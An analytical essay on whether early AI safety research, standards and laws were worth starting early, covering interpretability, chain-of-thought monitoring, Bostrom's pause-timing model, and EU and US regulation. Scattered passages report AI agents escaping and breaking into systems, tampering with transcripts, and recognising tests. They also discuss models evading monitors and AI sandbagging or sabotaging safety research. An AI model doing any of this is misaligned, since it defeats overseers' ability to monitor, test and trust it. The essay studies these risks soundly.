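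Mechanistic interpretability carried over to language models, but the early hopes for it held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first looked for single neurons that each stood for an idea, such as cats, but found none. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons worked better. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, and neurons 1 and 3 a chair. By 2025 the combinations had proved imprecise too. One labelled "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection. Different teams produced different maps of which combinations stood for which ideas in the same model, and lie detectors based on these maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

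In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. That December the interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they would work directly on safety problems and measure whether their methods helped. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested, making its good behaviour hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. They could do this without understanding the rest of the network.

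Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools for detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't express. For instance, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal numbers into readable text. Such tools already contribute to the monitors the company runs on its products, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

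The original aim may still be achievable. In the autumn of 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks mix ideas together. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron signals he audited in one open language model had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* describes this as good work that some people oversold, and quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer about it than outsiders. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful but says the field remains very far from a solution.

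The strongest argument for having started early is that interpretability takes a long time to develop. The researchers who examine today's models spent years working on smaller ones and learning which approaches fail. A company that first hired an interpretability team in 2026 would have had to repeat some of that work.

### Reasoning that people can read

None of the four programmes prepared for AI systems that write out their reasoning in ordinary language. MIRI's agents calculated with points and probabilities, and the Atari-playing systems didn't use language. Current models work through hard problems in a written *chain of thought*, which developers and automatic monitors can read. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called this an extraordinary safety advantage that nobody had expected.

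Early AI safety research has already proved valuable. In OpenAI's replay of the July escape, monitoring that reads the agents' written reasoning caught the escape in time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also relied on that reasoning during their six-day investigation at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had left for one another, but the main model was no longer available even for questions. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability, but Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate that company's own incidents.

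People had worried for years about how to find out what an AI system was thinking. Written reasoning gave a partial answer, as a by-product of efforts to make models better at hard problems. Nobody could have built a monitor for it in 2014, because nobody knew it would exist. This supports the case for learning as the technology develops, though developers still had to recognise the advantage and avoid losing it through training.

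The advantage may not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Ord thinks research that makes models more capable by making their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done, and wants a moral norm against it. If written reasoning stops being informative, developers will have to look inside the network instead, which would make the early interpretability work more valuable.

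### Whether others would have done it anyway

A method that safety researchers invented is worth much less if someone else would have invented it a year later. RLHF also made AI more useful, which may have done harm by bringing dangerous systems closer.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say that they follow the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. They made the approach work with large neural networks and on much harder tasks. Someone else would probably have done that before long, since companies also want systems that do what customers ask.

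In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023, Christiano defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, though he did not think every improvement in RLHF counts as progress on alignment. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because a model that simply imitates good examples does nearly as well.

One participant in the discussion of the post estimated that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant replied that people had underestimated language models and would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. They added that even if the $10 billion estimate was right, it was only 2–5% of a total investment of $200–500 billion, and might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

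In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI company Conjecture rejects this kind of reasoning. It argues that excusing work on capabilities because others would soon do the same is dangerous, and that the harm is greater than it may appear. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives RLHF a larger role than Christiano does. According to BetaKit, he said it made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google.

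An estimate of one or two weeks is hard to trust because it depends on guesses about what rival companies would have done. But if others would have produced RLHF six months later, its inventors brought both its harms and its benefits forward by about six months. Anyone who argues that RLHF did little harm because others would soon have produced it must also accept that it did little good, unless the early start had some lasting effect on safety. The most plausible such effect is the experience people gained with it.

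Safety work may have sped up AI more through scaling up language models than through RLHF. Amodei has confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI did early work on scaling. Its members thought people would take them and their safety concerns more seriously if they could forecast AI trends.

Describing problems carries less of this risk, but companies would have found some of the problems themselves. In 2016, agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games, and anyone who trains agents for a living eventually has to deal with reward hacking. Of these research programmes, companies seem least likely to have started interpretability on their own, because for years it offered them little to sell.

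People also disagree about whether the whole effort has helped. A sceptical reader of *The AI people have been right a lot*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, sees no clear evidence that the AI safety movement has changed AI's course for the better. The reader doubts that the movement even deserves credit for bringing the idea of dangerous AI to the public, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had already done so. This seems too harsh on the work on reward hacking, which researchers described in detail years before it became a serious problem. The objection about outcomes is harder to answer, because developers had that description and still trained models that cheat.

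### Research or recruitment

In 2014 Ord advised people to put most early effort into growth and direction, and to leave most specific research until later. When Toby Tremlett featured Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, he asked readers whether the movement should have invested more in community growth and less in research over the past decade.

Three people explained their answers. One leaned towards growing the effective altruism movement, because it still lacks the talent and influence that big problems demand, and because good recruitment projects had lost people and money to other work several times. But this person was not very confident, since the decade had been "a pretty marked success". Another recommended supporting the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over well-paid ones. The third was influenced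 mostly by a belief that people who expect AI soon dominate the discussion more than their forecasts deserve. Three comments are very little evidence, and the question was about the whole movement, which also works on poverty and animal welfare.

The careers of the early researchers are better evidence. Christiano led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Olah started interpretability research there. Many other researchers have joined them. *AI in 2025* describes a December 2025 workshop that more than 300 people attended, part of a series that began only months after ChatGPT's release.

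However, people trained in safety research can use their skills for other purposes. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, but it also builds some of the most capable models in the world. Anyone who considers its existence a success for early safety work should also count its part in the AI race as a harm.

These careers also make it hard to argue that growing the field should have come first. Ord expected 25 to 35 years before most of the danger from AI, but ChatGPT appeared eight years later. People who had spent those years only on recruitment would have had little practical experience by then. Christiano, Amodei and Olah built their expertise by working on real networks, including image recognisers and systems that played Atari games, which no longer need to be made safe.

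## Whether a late burst of work can replace early work

People who put off a job sometimes finish it sooner, because better tools appear while they wait. The first AI safety researchers spent years on idealised agents and Atari games. If a large team with much better tools could do the same work in the last year or two before AGI, there would be little reason to start earlier.

### Waiting for a faster computer

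In December 1999 five researchers at the University of Arizona worked out when it pays to delay a long calculation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today, and its owner waits s months before buying one. Then:

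finishing time = s + N ÷ 2^(s/18)

Waiting a month to start cuts the running time by about 3.8%. The owner gains only if that saving is more than a month, so the job has to take longer than about 26 months (the exact threshold is 18 ÷ ln 2). For a longer job, the owner should wait until a new computer could finish it in about 26 months, and then begin.

A 60-month job finishes soonest if its owner waits 26 × ln(60 ÷ 26), or about 21.7 months, before starting. The job then takes 26 months and ends 47.7 months from now, about a year earlier than with an immediate start. A 20-month job finishes soonest if it starts today.

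The result depends on computers continuing to improve. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation, points out that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If progress had stopped after the first year, the owner who waited 21.7 months would finish after 59.5 months and gain almost nothing.

Research also includes work that a faster computer doesn't shorten, such as learning the subject and deciding what a result means. If this work takes up half of the 60 months, the best wait is less than four months, and it finishes the research about a week sooner. Research also has what Ord calls serial depth, since people often can't design the second experiment until they have seen the results of the first.

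In Gottbrath and colleagues' model, a computer owner has to choose one machine and keep it. Researchers can start with today's tools and switch when better ones arrive, so starting early doesn't leave them stuck with slow equipment. But the money they spend early won't be available later, when each dollar might buy more.

### Bostrom's safety windfall

Nick Bostrom expects late work to go faster for a different reason. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a *safety windfall*.

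In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence. He compares them to a heart patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation. The surgeons may improve, but the patient could die while waiting. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if the superintelligence worked as intended and cured ageing.

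Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 1 person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch today and living for centuries. That loss is also about 2 points, so it nearly cancels the gain. An exact calculation puts the best wait at eight months.

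In this simple version the risk falls at the same rate throughout. Bostrom then adds the windfall by dividing the work into phases, with these assumed rates:

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a, just after AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% |

In phase 2a, researchers shape the real system and look for ways it can fail while they gradually increase its abilities. By 2b, they have found the easiest improvements, but advanced AI is helping them. In 2c, the greater difficulty of the remaining problems roughly offsets the benefit of having the system, and in 2d, only slow, fundamental research is left.

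Each percentage applies to the remaining risk. Phase 2a removes about 30% of the risk in under four months, and Phase 2b removes a quarter of the rest. Together they cut the risk by almost half in 16 months. At 5% a year, researchers working before AGI would need more than twelve years to achieve the same reduction.

Most of the pauses that Bostrom recommends are therefore short. If AGI is ten years away, a launch today would have a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that risk falls by 5% a year, then the risk is 30% when AGI arrives. Bostrom recommends pausing for 1.3 years, the length of the windfall, and then launching at a risk of about 16%. If the initial risk is 20%, the recommended pause is only 3.6 months. The long pauses come from cases such as an 80% risk with AGI already available, where he recommends waiting 6.3 years.

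Bostrom also works out what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. In the ten-year case with a 50% initial risk, he concludes that they should build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. They would then launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 16%, but ten years sooner.

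### Whether the windfall needs early work

Nobody has measured a safety windfall. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate a pattern he finds plausible, and he advises readers not to dwell on particular numbers. The incidents of 2026 give his idea some support. OpenAI could not write tests for a model that kept working around restrictions until it had such a model, and it used capable models to find gaps in its own defences. But OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor available to study when it trained Astra, and the new model did worse on alignment.

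The model also assumes that researchers will be ready to use the windfall. In phase 1, safety improves at a fixed rate per year, however many people work on it, and the windfall is the same size whether phase 1 lasts twenty years or is skipped. In practice, researchers need to know how to examine the new system. The people who study the internals of today's language models learned by spending years studying smaller networks.

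If, without this preparation, progress in phase 2a were no faster than in 2b, the 16 months would cut a 50% risk to about 34% instead of 26%. Skipping the early years would therefore leave the risk eight percentage points higher, an effect that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. His model can help people decide how long to pause, but it can't justify ending funding for early work, because it doesn't represent what that work contributes to the later phases.

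The windfall also depends on the system being safe to study. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first system able to overpower people will leave no time for such research. Bostrom's phases apply best when a system is capable enough to be informative but its developers can still contain it.

### Letting tests decide

So far the planner has known how dangerous the system is, which no real planner would. In a further version, the risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

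If AGI is available today, the seven values average 50%, and by the first test the average has fallen to 40%. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24%, because a safe system is more likely to pass, and failing raises it to about 64%. After each test, the planner decides whether to launch or keep working.

With testing, the launch date depends on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. In the ten-year case, a system that started at a 1% risk is delayed about five months on average, and one that started at 99% is delayed almost four years. Testing lengthens the average pause in that case from 1.3 years to about 2, and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.7% to 14.8%. In one of the other cases, it shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom counts both results as improvements because the longer delays apply to the systems that need them.

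These results assume that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. A system that recognised the tests and had the goal of being released could pass all of them, and each pass would make the planner more confident that it was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, though that doesn't mean it was hiding anything. A late burst of testing therefore requires tests that work even when the system can recognise them, and researchers can start developing those on current models.

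### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which shortens the pauses he recommends. Someone alive today has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during each year of delay and so missing the benefits. People who might be born in later centuries would lose very little from a delay of a few years, but extinction would mean they were never born.

A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much difference this makes. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years instead, and they would still expect to live about another thousand years.

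In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. Most people care what happens after they die, and Häggström thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can agree to an operation that endangers only the patient, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

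Bostrom responded on the forum to similar criticism, saying that he does not endorse this way of counting as the whole of ethics. He wanted to see what follows from one part of a complicated question, and he says the paper supports no particular policy by itself. Häggström anticipated this defence and rejects it because he thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later. Häggström also dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

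Another reader pointed out that ordinary medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this and finds that if the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI became available, the pause in the ten-year case with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 1.5, or to 6.3 years for people who care more about the distant future. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he leaves it out of his main results.

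These objections are strong reasons to distrust the lengths of the pauses, but they weaken the idea of a windfall much less. If safety research goes fastest just after AGI arrives, a month's pause then is worth more than a month's pause years earlier, no matter whose interests one counts.

### Whether anyone could make the pause happen

A late burst of safety work helps only if a developer pauses to do it. Bostrom would most like the leading developer to pause until a rival catches up. This needs no treaty or new regulator, and the pause ends on its own. But he thinks the leader is at most a few months ahead, and that it is unclear who the leader is.

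On his assumed rates, a company with a three-month lead could remove about 26% of the risk, more than half of what the full 16 months would achieve. If the windfall did not exist and safety improved at only 5% a year, the same three months would remove about 1%, and the company would have given up its lead for little reduction in risk. It would not know which case it was in when it decided to pause.

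Governments could impose a longer pause, alone or by agreement, but Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Development may move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Officials may also keep postponing the launch for the same reasons until the pause becomes permanent.

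Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But OpenAI's pauses this year have lasted about two weeks at most, compared with 3.6 months for phase 2a alone. Anyone who plans to do the safety work during a pause is relying on companies or governments to do something much harder than they have done so far.

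### Whether AI can do the late work

Even with a pause, a late burst of research needs far more researchers than the field has now, and people take years to train. Developers hope AI will supply the labour. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set out the company's aim to safely build an automated AI researcher.

OpenAI measured its progress in a second report that November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff without help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, but succeeded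 only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

This is fast progress, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of it may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. Agents also can't yet be left alone with a long project. A project of five such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, has about a 2% chance of succeeding if nobody corrects the mistakes. The chance is much higher if a person checks each step, but that takes the person's time. According to TechRadar, work that looks complete can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

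People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Those working on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Those working on the first stage of training said the same about GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But some of them had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

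### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI can decide which experiments to run. To separate this from programming, they had the model under test describe each experiment and interpret the results, while a second agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The eight tasks included preparing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task.

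Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best expert. If the expert reached a score in 20 hours and the model reached it in 10, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

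With a doubling time of three months instead of 18, the waiting calculation implies that any job longer than about 4.3 months finishes sooner if it is delayed. Somebody with a 60-month job should do nothing for the first 11 months and would finish before month 16. If all safety research sped up at this rate, most of it should wait.

But *TasteVal* covers only part of research. Its tasks come with a clear score that takes minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also did not ask the models to choose which problems were worth solving. The quality of the models' final results, as distinct from how quickly they reach the expert's level, doubles about every 15 months and has shown no acceleration.

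The models also won without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and found that all of them used or adapted published methods. The experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either, so this doesn't show that people would have been more original. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether its improvements were larger than chance variation.

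Some of OpenAI's researchers have noticed similar weaknesses in everyday work. According to Infobae, they said the company's agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before trying it on a larger scale. TechRadar reports that the agents also struggle to plan experiments. Between August and October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 58% of analytical tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

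These weaknesses may not last long, given how quickly the models are improving. For now, the evidence suggests that AI can take over much of the experimental work in safety research once someone has decided what to measure. Much of the early researchers' work was deciding what to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for instance, turned a vague worry about misbehaving machines into problems that people could run experiments on.

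### Trusting the results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), thinks that automating alignment research may well be possible and that much depends on it, but that alignment is harder to automate safely than most other research. The AI has to be good enough to do the work and safe enough to be trusted with it before anyone has fully solved alignment.

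Carlsmith sees evaluating alignment research as a central difficulty. Some of this research is *empirical*, such as testing whether a monitor catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and people can check the result by rerunning the test. Other research is *conceptual*, such as arguing that a method which works on today's models will still work on a superintelligence. There is no quick test for such an argument, and experts often disagree about whether it is any good.

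An AI might also do bad work on purpose. If it had aims of its own, it could hold back its best ideas or leave a subtle flaw in a safety method, and the flaw would be hardest to find in conceptual work. The OpenAI agents that tried to tamper with their transcripts in July were only trying to score well on an assignment, but their attempts show that developers can't simply trust an agent's account of its own work.

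Carlsmith suggests doing the empirical work first. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on monitoring and interpretability, and people could check the results. People could then use the improved tools to judge whether the systems are doing honest conceptual work. This makes a late burst more plausible, but the work has to happen in that order. A company cannot safely rely on its AI systems' conceptual work until the tools for checking that work exist, however many systems it has doing research.

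The speed of checking then limits the speed of research. If AI systems produce 100 results a week and people can properly check only ten, safety advances by ten results a week, and doubling the number of AI systems doesn't increase that rate. AI can help with the checking, but somebody still has to establish that the AI checkers are reliable. That takes years of experience, so a late burst of AI labour makes it more valuable to have trained people early.

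Companies can also use AI labour to make AI more capable. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows the problem with waiting for AI to do the safety work. AI that is better at research shortens both the time the work will take and the time available for it. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, because the company hired people and existing staff moved into the field. Companies would likewise have to decide to assign AI systems to safety research.

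### Problems that cannot be left to later AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider problems beyond alignment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would bring many hard decisions close together. They agree that people can leave many of these until later, when AI can give them better advice, but they think some problems have to be dealt with beforehand.

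One kind of problem arrives before AI help is available. A small group might use advanced AI to seize power while AI is still unable, or not permitted, to help anyone stop them. Once the group has control, good advice from AI is of little use to everyone else.

For other problems, the chance to act disappears early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of resources in space. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share them fairly while nobody knows who will reach them first. Once one country is ahead, it has much less reason to agree, even if an AI could design a perfect treaty.

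People also have to make sure that the later help from AI is good and that decision-makers use it. An AI adviser that flatters a minister is worse than no adviser, and officials who have never worked with a reliable system may ignore one when it matters most. Early work on trustworthy AI advice therefore makes a late burst of AI labour more useful on every other problem.

The argument for starting early still leaves a good deal for later. Waiting makes sense when a problem will remain open until better AI exists, people can easily test the answer, and mistakes can be corrected. Designing a particular monitor for a model that doesn't exist yet probably meets all three conditions, while preventing a seizure of power meets none of them.

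### Spending now or later

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model in 2022 to help AI safety funders decide how quickly to spend their money. Funders can save money and earn a return, or spend it to build up research and influence. Research and influence raise the chance that AGI goes well, but they take time to accumulate and gradually lose their value. The best schedule balances the return on savings against the risk that AGI will arrive before the funders have spent them.

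Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending 3% at most. The best rate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. In their model, the sooner it arrives, the more funders should spend straight away.

An example shows why the date matters so much. Suppose a fund has $100 million, earns 5% a year, and AGI arrives after five years. If the fund spends 3% of its money at the start of each year, it will have spent about $16 million when AGI arrives and have $110 million left. If it spends 20% a year, it will have spent about $73 million and have $42 million left. If AGI were forty years away, the fund would have time to spend more in total at the 3% rate than at the 20% rate.

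If developers paused after AGI arrived, funders could spend their savings on AI researchers to do safety work, and each dollar would achieve far more than it would have before. If nobody paused, the money would come too late. Funders can't be sure of a pause, so they have reason to save some of their money but not most of it.

An AI attempt at one of the tasks in *TasteVal* already costs about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, and the price may fall further. This suggests that funders who pay people today to run experiments with a clear score are buying work that will soon be much cheaper. Early money is better spent on training people to judge research and working out what to measure, because a late burst of AI labour would depend on both.

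## How long standards, laws and institutions take to prepare

People who can judge safety research still need rules to apply and an organisation with the power to apply them, and both take years to set up. Standards committees, legislatures and companies have all tried to write rules for AI systems that did not exist yet. Some began long enough ago that we can now see how their attempts turned out.

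### The gap between research and investment

Network engineers tell a story about when to write a technical standard, which they usually credit to David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. In the story, a new technology brings a burst of research and then a wave of investment in products, like two elephants walking in line. A committee should write its standard in the gap between them. If it starts too early, it fixes a design that nobody understands yet, and if it starts too late, companies have already spent billions on incompatible products and will ignore the standard. When the second elephant follows close behind the first, it crushes the committee, which has too little time between research and investment to write a good standard.

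Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, recalls that in 1992 Clark urged the engineers who write the internet's standards to deal with "distant elephants" such as security and the supply of addresses. That talk made a different point from "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants", which Clark mentions on his web page with the comment "I never said that". Fourteen years after the talk, Bradner thought ATM, a rival way of running networks, was about the only one of the distant elephants that had come to nothing. Engineers wrote a new addressing standard in the 1990s, but the old one had spread so widely that networks still haven't finished switching.

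The story and the talk are compatible, because a committee can study a problem for years before it settles on a solution. But the story assumes that research slows down before the big investments begin. The leading AI companies do research and sell products at the same time, so there may never be a gap between research and investment.

### The EU AI Act and its late standards

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the process can take. Its strictest duties for products apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can also comply without the standards, but it then has to find its own way to prove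 compliance, which costs more.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee's secretariat, gives most of the early dates.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| The Commission asks for standards | May 2023 | 25 |
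| The Act comes into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| First deadline for the standards | April 2025 | 48 |
| The standards bodies adopt the first standard | July 2026 | 63 |
| First date for stand-alone high-risk duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| The first standard gains legal effect | October 2026 | 66 |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk duties | December 2027 | 80 |
| New date for high-risk AI inside other products | August 2028 | 88 |

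The CEN-CENELEC committee had 23 months to write the standards for the EU AI Act, and took 38 to adopt the first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives companies legal protection only after the Commission has checked that the standard reflects the law. This check took about three months for the first standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

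### Why the standards ran late

Lack of knowledge was one cause. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, points out that the Commission had asked for standards in areas that had no established good practice. A committee can usually adapt what careful companies already do, but here it had to work out good practice itself.

The committee also needed agreement among hundreds of experts from more than 20 countries. They included people from businesses, universities and consumer groups, and many had never drafted a standard before. In another post, Smith describes heated disputes over working methods and over who could take part. To speed up the work, the standards bodies asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This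 was probably quicker, but it gave fewer people a say in documents that are supposed to represent a consensus.

Smith also lists delays in other industries, including the revision of Europe's main cement standard, which has taken more than ten years. Engineers understand cement very well, so this delay suggests that agreement can be harder to reach than knowledge. If much of the delay comes from getting people to agree, starting earlier would help even when nobody knows what the technology will look like. A committee can settle its membership, voting rules and vocabulary before it has anything technical to decide.

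Like the standards bodies, the European Commission was running late. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission's guidance was overdue and that some countries had struggled to appoint authorities to enforce the Act.

### When the work would have had to start

The first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect. For the standard to be ready by August 2026, the Commission had to request it by March 2023. The request came two months after that.

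The cybersecurity standard is further behind. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft was due to go out for public comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, and publication is expected in January 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to check it, the whole process will take 47 months, so work needed to start by September 2022 to finish by the time the law requires companies to comply. Even with that start, companies would have had no time to apply the standard before the deadline.

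A committee that started on time would have begun writing security rules for AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released and the most important type of system came into wide use. The actual committee later had the same difficulty. According to Anthropic (2026), language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, the same month the standards bodies adopted their first standard, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

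This matters less for some high-risk systems than for others. For decades, banks have used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, and a standard on biased data could cover those models without anyone foreseeing chatbots. The committee could have finished such a standard early and left the security of AI agents until later, but the request set one deadline for all the standards.

### The 2026 delay

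The EU responded by postponing the deadline. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone high-risk duties would have applied. The National Law Review reports that those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the delay is meant to allow more time for standards, tools and guidelines.

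If the cybersecurity standard takes legal effect in April 2027, companies will have about eight months to apply it. Without the delay, they would have had to comply with duties that nobody had yet translated into technical terms. The drawback is that people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait another 16 months for the protections.

Some rules can take effect much faster. The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force. Legislators could describe the harm directly, so they did not need a committee to say how a safe version should work.

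### Duties to publish, report and submit to audits

American states have mostly avoided technical limits on the most advanced AI. Their laws tell developers to follow certain procedures:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
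| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

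California took 23 months to bring an AI law into effect. A state senator introduced a bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. The EU will have taken 80 months to apply its duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems. The comparison is unfair to the EU, because its law covers far more kinds of AI and had to satisfy 27 countries, but part of the difference comes from what the laws require.

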